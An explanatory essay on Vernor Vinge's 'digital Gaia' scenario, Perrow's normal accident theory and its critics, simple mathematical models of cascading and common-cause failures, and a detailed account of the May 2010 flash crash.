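# Fast cascading failures in networked automated systems and Vernor Vinge's "digital Gaia"

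## What did Vinge mean by a digital Gaia, and what dangers did he see in it?

Digital Gaia is a scenario in which the small computers inside everyday objects, joined in one network, become effective enough together to count as a superhuman being. The phrase comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. Vinge separately predicted that physical reality would become as volatile as financial markets. Some later events look like this second prediction coming true without the first. In 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and in 2024 one faulty security update stopped millions of computers in a morning. Neither involved a superhuman mind. Whether this interpretation is right depends mostly on evidence from markets, cloud computing and power grids, but also on what Vinge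 meant, and his texts do not support it as neatly as one might expect.

Digital Gaia is one branch of Vinge's larger idea of a technological singularity. He used the term "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982 and set out the argument at a NASA symposium in 1993. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines it as the point at which technology creates entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Such entities would speed up progress, including the design of better minds, so the next generation would arrive even faster. Human forecasts would stop working beyond that point. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by those dates in 2008 and 2010.

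### From an aside to a scenario

The 1993 essay lists four routes to the singularity: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Digital Gaia is not on the list, but networks of embedded systems appear in a parenthesis, in a passage about how the event might look from outside. If networking had spread far enough into such systems, Vinge wrote, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened." In this passage, the runaway intelligence begins elsewhere, and people notice it through the embedded systems. Vinge later told Richard Marshall, in an interview for 3:AM Magazine, that leaving digital Gaia off the list was one of the few things he would change.

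An embedded processor is a computer built into another object, such as a car's brakes, to sense or control something. *Embrace the Swarm*, an essay from the late 1990s, put the number of these chips at 6 billion, compared with 200 million conventional computers, and described them as dumb chips built for limited purposes. Vinge's fiction already featured much more advanced devices. His 1999 novel *A Deepness in the Sky* has "localizers", black specks about a millimeter long that work together as a sensor network. In *Sensor Network Technology in Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky*, the computer scientist John Regehr writes that each node of such a network has a low-power computer with its own small energy supply, a radio for exchanging data with other nodes, sensors, and actuators (parts that move or switch something).

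Vinge explained how the real world might get there in a 2006 talk to game developers in Austin, which Wallace (2006) transcribed in *vernor vinge on out cyberworld*. First, manufacturers put microcontrollers into machines such as typewriters because software is cheaper than moving parts. They then network the chips, because that pays too. Next, the chips become cheap enough to throw away and gain sensors and effectors. The last step, which Vinge thought much harder, is for every node to determine its location in three-dimensional space. Densely packed nodes can do this without GPS by locating themselves relative to one another. Millions of objects then hold a record of what they are, where they are and what is next to them, and they can pass messages from neighbor to neighbor across the world. Vinge described reality at this stage as "its own database". He added that the real world would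 in a sense have awakened, but only in the way that phones are smart, not with human intelligence.

That is a weak sense of waking up, and a fair amount of it is now ordinary. Vinge used a stronger sense two years later in an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces the essay's list of five scenarios, which includes digital Gaia as a separate scenario alongside artificial intelligence, intelligence amplification (making people smarter through their computers), biomedical improvement and the Internet. In the digital Gaia scenario, the networked chips inside objects become "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being".

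Vinge's word "effective" makes the criterion what the network can do. It need not be conscious or resemble a person. He describes his Internet scenario in nearly the same words, except that humanity is part of the being. In Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a shortened version of the magazine's special issue, Vinge says that an Internet singularity would leave room to argue about whether anything had happened. Digital Gaia would be "less deniable", because the everyday world would become palpably strange: "reality itself would wake up." The result would be beyond human intelligence and nothing like a human. So if people have to argue about whether digital Gaia has arrived, by Vinge's account it probably hasn't.

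By July 2010 Vinge was more confident. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk at an AI conference, called digital Gaia a "clearcut, credible path" and described it as extremely widespread networked sensors, effectors and logic, some free-standing and some inside people and all their artifacts. Journalists liked to compare the singularity to a religious apocalypse, and Vinge replied that if this branch of it resembled any religion, it was animism, the belief that spirits live in ordinary things. He also told the education researcher John Moravec, in *The Singularity and schools*, that digital Gaia resembled animism and was "probably the weirdest of all possibilities".

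### What worried him

Vinge said surprisingly little about what a digital Gaia might do to people. The 2010 notes state that every path has its own danger. For intelligence amplification, the danger is that humans are "naturally bloody-minded", so a sudden jump in their abilities would not be especially safe. The notes list no specific danger for digital Gaia. Vinge gave that talk ten weeks after the stock market's flash crash of May 2010, but the notes don't mention the crash.

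Vinge comes closest to a specific worry about digital Gaia in his conversation with Marshall, though only by implication. He says there that the "great virtue" of three of the paths (amplification, the Internet and biomedicine) is that they give humans a means of guiding the transition. He leaves digital Gaia and pure AI out of that group, so his worry is presumably that people could not guide the transition if it came through digital Gaia. That is a worry about controlling a mind rather than about machines breaking down.

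In the Austin talk, Vinge raised more mundane worries that apply even if the hardware never wakes. He said embedded processors were already common enough to be "kind of scary", without saying why. Someone might hijack a wearable display, and a wearer who kept it on would see things that were not there. The scale of surveillance these networks allow also frightened him. He reminded an audience of game designers that a game company can sell a bug as a feature, but that this doesn't work for software that lands aircraft. He also offered them a rule for thinking up inventions: almost anything one can do inside an operating system will now have serious implications in the real world. Vinge meant this as encouragement, but the rule applies equally to crashes and viruses, which also happen inside operating systems.

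In a 2011 interview for the science fiction site io9, now available as Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, the interviewer asked Vinge whether he imagined the singularity differently than he had in the 1990s. He answered that he thought the world was headed for a state where "physical reality has the same volatility as financial markets." Reading this as a warning about networked machines is an interpretation, because he did not mention digital Gaia, embedded processors or any kind of failure, and the rest of his answer, which begins with "But", is hopeful. He said the change could help people live together, since economics already leads people to trust unrelated strangers thousands of miles away, and a step beyond that would be friendship across species.

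It is a reasonable one, I would say the best available, if one sets it beside an interview from three years before.

In the Locus interview *Vernor Vinge* (2008), Vinge recommends *The Black Swan* by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who had made good money in the financial markets. Taleb divides the world into "Mediocristan", where ordinary statistics work, and "Extremistan", where surprises can be deadly (or wonderful) without limit and past data is a poor guide to them. Vinge commented, "The more artifice and intelligence is at play, the deeper you are into Extremistan." Together, the two interviews suggest that as software takes over the behavior of physical things, those things start to produce the kind of surprises that markets produce. Vinge never quite wrote this down, and he allowed for good surprises as well as bad.

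Volatility is also different from failure. In finance, volatility usually means the standard deviation of returns, which is roughly the typical size of price changes around their average. A market can be highly volatile for years without ever halting trading, and a measure based on daily closing prices would have recorded the flash crash as little more than a bad day. Vinge proposed no equivalent measure for physical reality, so anyone who wants to test the idea has to pick one. The obvious candidate is how often, how suddenly and how widely things stop working, which is closer to Taleb's surprises than to textbook volatility.

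### The Machines Stop

Vinge had written directly about machines failing six years before the io9 interview, in notes for a talk at USENIX, a conference for people who build computer systems. The notes sketch four futures (Vinge, 2005). In the first, titled "The Machines Stop", computer hardware improves exponentially and then collapses, leaving no computers.

Vinge wrote that "maybe" the mother of all software failures could bring this about. He was sure that "enormous service disruptions" lay ahead, some from software itself and some from deliberate attacks on it. But his stated intuition was that software would not cause a complete failure as long as the world used many different software solutions. He worried more about hardware, because certain semiconductor parts are the same everywhere and semiconductors are in nearly everything, so one threat to those parts could affect nearly everything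 at once. The obvious example was an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics, but Vinge insisted that the threat in principle went beyond any one weapon.

Vinge then asked why nobody was doing much about the danger. His answer was that people happily ignore a catastrophic risk when nobody can quantify it and the rewards of the risky behavior keep getting better. He applied this to embedded microcontrollers and networks of them, which he wrote make most goods "as cheap as dirt" but put everyone "way out on a limb". He proposed two modest remedies. He wanted to encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, which "might save civilization", and to have people discuss the known threats without assuming that a technology they badly need can't be all that dangerous.

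The same notes also describe digital Gaia, without using the name. Under a separate heading for the singularity, Vinge lists networks of communicating embedded processors and adds, "The physical world awakes". The same chips therefore appear in two futures, one in which they wake up and one in which they stop. So Vinge himself had the idea of a danger that involves no mind, but he presented it as an alternative to the awakening, not as an early stage of it.

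The two come closest in the 2008 essay, where Vinge defends the possibility of a "hard takeoff", a singularity that transforms the world in hours. Gizmodo quotes his reasons, which include "the known potential of rapid malcode", with the Slammer worm as the example. Slammer was a self-copying program that spread across the internet within minutes in January 2003. It is weak support for a claim about minds, because a worm shows how quickly code can copy itself onto machines that share a flaw, and copying is very different from thinking. Slammer is much better evidence of how quickly connected machines can go wrong together.

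Vinge worried more about war between great nations than about any of these dangers. When the website Edge asked its contributors in 2013 what people should be worried about, Vinge (2013), in *MADness*, chose such a war as the known danger that was both likely in the next few decades and capable of destroying civilization. He told Marshall that the singularity would probably be a very good thing for humanity.

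### Four claims in one

The idea that we already have the volatility of Vinge's digital Gaia but not its mind combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: processors are everywhere, they react fast, they fail together, and they don't form a mind.

Even in the 1990s, it was hard to dispute that processors were everywhere, since that is mostly a matter of counting them. But this proves little, because a chip in a rice cooker that communicates with nothing can't do much more harm than spoiling a meal.

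Whether a digital Gaia would have a mind is much harder to determine. Vinge's standard is effectiveness, but the special issue that carried his essay also contains a rival standard. In Zorpette and Horgan, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argue that consciousness depends on integrated information, meaning the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate independently. Their example is the sensor in a one-megapixel camera. Even if each of its million light detectors could only be on or off, the sensor could register 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different patterns. Yet the detectors work independently, so the sensor as a whole generates no integrated information. Vinge did not require consciousness, so this does not refute him, but it does show why a large number of chips is not enough to establish a mind. Cascading failures are not enough either,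 since a network can be connected well enough to spread a fault and still accomplish nothing as a whole. If anything, frequent collapse is evidence against a digital Gaia, because a network that keeps collapsing is not very effective.

Speed can improve safety, as it does in a car's brake chip that reacts in milliseconds. The trouble comes from tight coupling, where the link between parts has so little slack or delay that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Cars that follow each other too closely on a highway are tightly coupled. When the front car brakes hard, the driver behind has no time to respond, however good the brakes are. With a longer gap, the same cars would be fine at the same speed.

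Parts of a system can fail together in two ways. In a cascade, each failed part makes others fail, as when one bicycle tips over and knocks down the rest of the row. In a common-cause failure, many parts fail because they share a flaw or an input, not because one made another fail. For example, a power cut resets both the oven clock and the microwave clock.

Vinge feared that identical semiconductors could all fail from a common cause, and variety is a good defense against that. It does much less against a cascade, in which each failure triggers the next, because a failure can spread between systems of different designs. His 2005 reassurance about software therefore covers only part of the problem, and only while the software really is varied. It doesn't address what happens when different systems depend on one another, as trading programs do when each responds to prices that the others have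 just moved.

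## How does a small fault turn into a large failure?

A stuck valve or a wrong price usually does little harm by itself. It can bring down a whole system only if its effects spread to other parts before someone stops them. The best-known explanation of why faults can always spread in some systems comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and expanded it into the book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

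### Perrow's argument

During the accident a relief valve failed and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An emergency system pumped in more water. Pressure then rose in one vessel, the pressurizer, while it fell in the reactor core, and nobody on duty understood why. The operators feared overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut back the emergency water, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted. The rest survived because someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what the others had missed. Perrow counts four separate failures in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article that summarizes his theory. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four on its own.

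Perrow blamed two properties of the plant, tight coupling and interactive complexity. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. An assembly line has little of it, since a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end, but a chemical plant has a lot, because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can disrupt the second.

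An odder example is Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, where an oil rig drilled through the lake bed into a salt mine. The people running the rig and the mine understood none of the connections between them. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Normal Accidents*, the lake drained in seven hours, and the canal that led to the Gulf of Mexico reversed course and formed a 150-foot waterfall, though nobody died.

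The danger comes when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, though a system can have one property without the other. In Perrow's scheme, a dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails, people can see what is happening but can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can fill in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

He reasons that nothing people build is perfect, so small failures happen all the time. In a complex system, two or more of them will occasionally combine and get around safeguards built for single failures. The operators then face something they have never seen, and they usually mistake it for something familiar and respond to that. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before they can correct their mistake. More safeguards do not necessarily help, because each one is another part that can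 interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off in 1966, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

"Normal" here means built in, and something built in can still be very rare. A *Book Review* on Ohio University's website quotes Perrow's explanation: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

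Perrow also thought that such systems were nearly impossible to manage well. Because they are tightly coupled, events move fast and they need central control by the people at the top, who alone can see the whole plant. But they are also complex, so they need local control by the people close to the equipment, who alone can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He saw no way to have both, and concluded that society should abandon some of the most dangerous systems, shrink them, or redesign them with simpler interactions and more slack.

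### The reply from the flight deck

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to avoid such accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and the group also studied air traffic control and the management of a Californian power grid. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that Perrow's view of accidents as normal in such systems "appears to be as well grounded in experience as in theory." But a few organizations did dangerous, complicated work every day with hardly any serious errors. Researchers in this tradition credit habits such as constant attention to small problems and a willingness to let the people who know the equipment override a foolish rule in a crisis.

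Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 of the Navy's aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Good habits probably explain part of the drop, but these figures can't show how much. They aren't adjusted for the number of flights, and over those decades carriers also gained angled flight decks and better landing aids.

A more damaging problem is that the organizations in the study may not have been tightly coupled. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handoffs between them, and they keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere.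 If these organizations were loosely coupled, the Berkeley cases support Perrow's argument about coupling but weaken his claim that accidents are inevitable, since engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. That seems to me the most useful result of the dispute. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge, however, that simple and loosely coupled designs are often less efficient.

### Are famous disasters a fair sample?

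Perrow drew his theory largely from accidents, which are a skewed sample of how systems behave. He acknowledged that when investigators find conditions A and B at a wrecked plant, they blame A and B, and nobody looks for plants that had both conditions and no accident. Hollnagel and Macleod make a related point in *The imperfections of accident analysis*. Workers constantly adjust what they do to fit the circumstances, trading thoroughness against efficiency, and this is why work mostly goes well. An investigator who sees such a shortcut only when it goes wrong will overestimate its danger.

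A fault also needs bad luck to become a disaster. After a Union Carbide chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a similar disaster, because the other conditions were missing. Perrow did not count the most famous cases as normal accidents. He blamed Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill on large, avoidable mistakes. Hopkins therefore complains in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and that its concepts are too vague to determine which accidents belong in it.

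The vagueness matters because it can make the argument circular. Perrow admitted, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have judged an industry's complexity and tight coupling partly by its accident rate. Even so, his chart fits the record badly. It puts nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, though none has ever detonated by accident, and manufacturing in the safest, though oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) concludes that it doesn't appear to be. A system that has never had an accident could still have one, and analysts can draw the boundary of "the system" so that a given event counts or doesn't. The paper still recommends that engineers learn the theory, because society keeps building as though it were false.

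*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) tested the theory on 70 US petroleum refineries instead of starting from disasters. Wolf compared the refineries' accidental releases of hazardous substances from 1993 to 1997 with the resources available to them, which he treated as a factor in coupling. He found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) and suggested that budget decisions can tighten a plant's coupling as much as its chemistry does. "Validated" is too strong for a correlation in one industry, but the study is better evidence than another account of Three Mile Island.

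The year 2000 bug, the case closest to Vinge's embedded processors, did not cause a large failure. Computers and embedded chips all over the world were at risk because many stored the year as two digits. Perrow attributes the outcome mostly to repairs made beforehand. Some cash machines, traffic lights and power plants still failed, but those failures stayed isolated, which he took as a sign that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought."

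So Perrow's two properties are worth looking for in a design, even if they are a poor basis for ranking whole industries. They are qualitative, but a few simple models provide some numbers.

### Branching

Suppose each failure directly causes n further failures on average, a number called the branching ratio. One initial failure then leads to an average of n failures in the next step, n² in the step after that, and so on. If n is below 1, the average total, including the initial failure, is 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n). That is 2 failures when n is 0.5, 10 when n is 0.9, and 100 when n is 0.99, so a small increase in n adds many more failures when n is already close to 1.

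The average can also mislead. If the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern when many things each have a small, independent chance of happening), slightly more than half of initial faults end after one or two failures, even at n = 0.99. The average is still 100 failures because a few faults cause thousands. Someone who had watched a handful of faults end quickly could easily conclude that the system was safe.

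When n is above 1, the terms grow. At n = 2, the twentieth step alone adds about a million failures (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576). Under the same assumption, about one fault in five still dies out because the first few failures happen to cause no others.

The same cascade can be fast or slow, depending on how long the machinery takes to complete each step. Twenty steps take 0.2 seconds at 10 milliseconds each, and three hours and twenty minutes at ten minutes each.

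The model is crude, since no real system has an endless supply of parts to break, but engineers apply this kind of thinking to real equipment. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data* (2018), for example, uses a power utility's records to derive a measure of how far outages spread.

### Shifting load

When parts share a job, each failure leaves more work for the others, so later failures do more damage than earlier ones. A fixed branching ratio is therefore wrong for these systems, because it means that each failure causes the same number of further failures on average.

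Suppose ten parallel power lines can each carry 100 units and are each carrying 80. If one line fails, the other nine take over its load and each carries 800/9, or about 89 units, so the system holds. If a second line fails, the remaining eight each carry exactly 100, which is still within the limit but leaves no spare capacity.

If each line instead carries 92 units, losing one means the other nine must carry 920/9, or about 102 units each, which is more than their capacity. If one of those fails before the others, the remaining eight must carry 115 units each, and after another failure, the remaining seven must carry about 131. All ten lines fail, and the later ones fail under a heavier overload than the earlier ones.

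The lines can survive the loss of one if each carries no more than 90 units. For N equal lines, the limit is (N − 1)/N of each line's capacity. It is easy to cross because a load of 91 looks no different from a load of 89 while all the lines are working. Operators also gain by crossing it, since lines that carry 92 units deliver 15% more than lines that carry 80, with the same equipment, as long as nothing breaks. Perrow complained that competition pushes owners across industry to run their systems "hotter, faster, bigger".

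In real grids, electricity doesn't divide evenly among the lines, so one line may overload while another has room to spare. Changes also travel a long way. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) gives the example of a disturbance in Atlanta that could show up in frequency measurements in Albany, New York. Computer services shift load too, and in some, the overload continues after its trigger is gone.

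### Thresholds

Many parts of a network fail only when enough of the parts around them are in trouble. A factory may keep running after it loses one supplier out of ten, but stop after it loses one out of three. Duncan Watts, then a sociologist at Columbia University, built a model on this idea in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). He had fads and riots in mind as well as power failures.

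In Watts's model, many nodes (people, firms or machines) are linked at random. A node fails once at least a fraction φ of its neighbors have failed, and it never recovers. Watts makes one node fail and sees how far the failures spread.

Take φ = 0.18, a value he used himself. A node with five neighbors loses 20% of them when one fails, which is over the threshold, so it fails too. A node with six neighbors loses only about 17% and survives until a second one goes. Watts calls a node "vulnerable" if a single failed neighbor is enough to topple it, and here that means any node with five neighbors or fewer. A large cascade can start from one failure only if the vulnerable nodes link up into a cluster that runs through the whole network. He expressed the tipping point as an equation:

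Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ = z

Here pₖ is the share of nodes that have k neighbors, ρₖ is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbors. Dividing both sides by z turns the left side into a branching ratio. A random link leads to a node with k neighbors with probability k·pₖ/z. That node is vulnerable with probability ρₖ, and if it fails it exposes its k − 1 other neighbors. If the ratio is above 1, a single failure has some chance of setting off a huge cascade, and if it is below 1, the damage stays local. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) derives the same kind of condition, in which one quantity must exceed 1, for a more general version of the model.

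Adding connections can raise or lower this ratio, because a failure can reach more nodes but each node depends less on any one neighbor. With φ = 0.18 and links placed at random, the ratio is 0.5 when nodes have half a neighbor on average, 1.9 when they have three, and 0.3 when they have eight. Large cascades are therefore possible only when the average is between about one neighbor and about six. With fewer links, a failure can't reach enough nodes to spread widely, and with more, most nodes keep working after losing one neighbor.

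Near the top of the range, large cascades are rare and come without warning. Watts ran 1,000 trials there, on networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 neighbors. The initial failure died out in 999 trials and spread to the entire system in one. The shock in that trial was no bigger than in the others, and anyone watching beforehand would have called the network extremely stable. Near the bottom of the range, small cascades are common, medium ones less so and large ones occasional, which gives some warning.

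Whether extra links protect a real network depends on how its parts fail. A computer that catches a virus from a single contact has no threshold of Watts's kind, so more contacts only increase its risk. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) contrasts ordinary infections, which take off when their rate of spread is above 1/z, with Watts's cascades, which need a threshold below 1/z. Additional links therefore always help an infection spread but can stop a cascade.

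Watts's results also make Vinge's trust in varied software look less safe, since variety can protect a system or weaken it, depending on what varies. When Watts gave the nodes different thresholds around the same average, large cascades became possible over a wider range of networks, because some nodes were now easier to topple and could pass the failure on. Varying the number of links made networks sturdier against random shocks, though a failure that began at a highly connected node was more likely to spread. Watts acknowledged that random networks are not very realistic, and that he had too little data to say which real systems behave like his model.

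### Common cause

Many machines can also fail at once without affecting one another. If a company has 1,000 machines and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, an average of 10 will fail each month, whatever the cause.

Suppose each of 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, so that an average of 10 fail. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most months have between 7 and 13 failures, and the chance of 30 in a month is less than one in a million. If a shared flaw makes all the machines fail together or not at all, there are no failures in 99 months out of 100, on average, and 1,000 in the remaining month. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 99. A company that knew only the average would plan for 10 repairs a month in both cases. In the second case, it would almost always have too many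 technicians, but it would have far too few when the machines failed. Most real groups of machines fall between these two cases, as do AI models whose errors partly overlap.

Adding machines reduces the standard deviation relative to the average only if the machines fail independently. With 100,000 independent machines, the average rises to 1,000 and the standard deviation to about 31, which is 3% of the average instead of roughly a third. If the machines share a flaw, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the average, however many the company buys.

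A shared weakness can defeat a backup. Two safety devices that each fail 1% of the time will both fail about once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent, but may both fail as often as once in 100 if they have the same weakness. Leveson and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had a second rubber O-ring in case the first one leaked. The first ring's failure led to the second's, and the backup had helped persuade managers that it was safe to launch in cold weather.

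A common-cause failure can look just like a cascade from outside, but the remedies differ. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee of the US Federal Reserve, shows this for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions of their own. The paper analyzes a large group of agents built on the same AI model. Dividing the group into separate segments can keep a failure from spreading between agents, but it does nothing about a flaw in the model they share, and part of the risk remains however large the group gets. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, but the point is sound and applies beyond AI, since disconnecting two machines won't help if both have the same bug.

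### The time left for people

People can stop a cascade only if they can act between its steps. When n = 2, each failure causes two more. If each step takes ten minutes and an operator needs half an hour to understand the alarm and respond, three steps will pass and 15 parts will have failed (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). This is serious damage, but the operator can still save the rest of the system.

Now suppose n is 1.01, so the cascade barely grows at each step. Each step takes 10 milliseconds, and the operator needs just one minute to respond. Most initial faults will die out. If one doesn't, 6,000 steps pass before the operator acts, and 1.01 to the power of 6,000 is roughly 10 to the power of 26. The cascade would run out of parts to break long before the minute was up. The cascade with the lower n is more dangerous here because nobody can respond to it in time.

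Someone waiting for a light to change takes about a quarter of a second to press a button, even without having to think. *Self-organised criticality in high frequency finance* (Turiel and Aste, 2021) cites earlier research on crashes between 2006 and 2011 that found a change at around 500 milliseconds, below which all trading was between machines. Automatic safeguards can act that quickly, but people can't. In a pure common-cause failure, even a very fast operator can't help until repairs begin, because there is no sequence of failures to interrupt.

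People do not always use slack well. The operators at Three Mile Island had hours, and spent much of that time acting on a wrong idea of what was happening. But slack does improve their chances, as an earlier accident suggests. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. According to Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), that reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and its operators found the faulty valve and bypassed it before the core was damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then wrote a memo urging it to warn other plants about the mistake. The memo was still circulating in the company a year and a half later, when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water with their reactor near full power.

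## What caused the 2010 flash crash, and was speed to blame?

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main American stock indices dropped by 5% or more in about four and a half minutes. Traders had only that long to work out what was wrong, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had hours. Soon after the drop, some shares sold for a penny, but by 3 p.m. most prices were close to normal again. No economic news explained the plunge or the recovery.

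Investigators still disagree about what caused the flash crash, even though exchanges record every trade and investigators could follow the crash almost second by second. Nobody can follow most industrial accidents that closely.

### How the futures market fell

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account in September 2010. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their summary and part of a New York Times article about the report.

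Traders were already nervous before the crash. The day began with bad news about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 2.5%. Liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price far, had also fallen. One way to measure it is to add up the standing orders to buy. For the E-Mini, the contract at the center of the crash, that total had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

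An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was worth a little over $50,000 in 2010. E-Minis trade only electronically, on a CME Group exchange in Chicago. Because so many kinds of traders use them, their price tends to move shortly before share prices do.

At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Officials identified the seller to the New York Times as Waddell & Reed, a firm in Kansas. Barclays had supplied the program, but Waddell & Reed set it to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The firm had made a sale of this kind before, using both orders entered by hand and several programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts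 took more than five hours to sell then, compared with 20 minutes this time.

The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell in fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between linked prices. They bought the cheap futures while selling the matching shares or funds that track the index, which spread the fall from the Chicago futures market to the stock market. The E-Mini and the largest index fund both lost about 3% in those four minutes.

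Then, for 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth. They traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing orders to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped all trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

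The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points from the previous day's close, which is the figure people usually remember. It lost a little over 600 of those points in the crash itself.

### How shares came to sell for a penny

Individual shares hit their worst prices after the futures had turned upward. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy or sell a share at any moment, had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. Around 2:45 many of those systems stopped, and people had to decide whether to switch them back on. They worried that the prices on their screens might be wrong, and that the exchanges might cancel some of their trades but not the ones that offset them. Because everything was falling at once, some also feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about.

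A significant number of trading firms left the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. Sell orders kept arriving, many of them from small investors who had set their shares to sell automatically if the price dropped. For some shares, the only remaining offers were stub quotes, placeholders at absurd prices that market makers posted because the rules required them to always quote a price. As a result, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

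Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those securities' 2:40 prices. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, and the indices closed down about 3%.

Automatic pauses therefore helped in one market and did harm in another. The exchange's pause stopped both buyers and sellers and gave them five seconds to adjust their orders, but a market maker's private pause removed a buyer while sellers kept trading. Halting trading on only one of several exchanges can cause a similar problem. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in Accenture 18 seconds later, but according to CME Group's account, orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers, and the shares kept falling.

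The crash was partly a cascade and partly a common-cause failure. Arbitrageurs passed the fall from one market to the next. The market makers could all fail without triggering one another, because they were watching the same prices and had set similar limits. This is also close to Perrow's description of safeguards that each make sense alone but combine badly. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* makes the comparison explicitly, calling modern markets interactively complex and tightly coupled, like a nuclear plant.

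Unlike the damage from a nuclear plant accident, much of the flash crash's damage existed only in records, which the exchanges could change. That evening they agreed to cancel every trade that was 60% or more off, though some people still lost money. This large difference matters for Vinge's idea that physical reality might become as volatile as a market, because nobody can cancel a collision between two cars.

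### The loop between volume and selling

The selling program sold faster when trading volume rose, on the usually sensible assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. But its own sales added to volume, and so did every trade in which one fast firm passed a contract to another. The added volume made the program sell faster, which could raise volume again. The branching ratio from the previous section gives an idea of how strong this feedback loop could get.

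Suppose the program sells 100 contracts to people who keep them. This raises volume by 100, so the program sells 9 more in the next minute, then about 1 more, for a total of roughly 110. The branching ratio is 0.09, and the feedback adds little. If each contract instead changes hands another five times before reaching someone who keeps it, every sale adds six contracts to volume and the ratio rises to 0.54. With ten further trades per contract, the ratio is 0.99 and total sales would eventually reach 10,000. These numbers of further trades are invented, but in the worst 14 seconds the fast traders bought and sold about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings.

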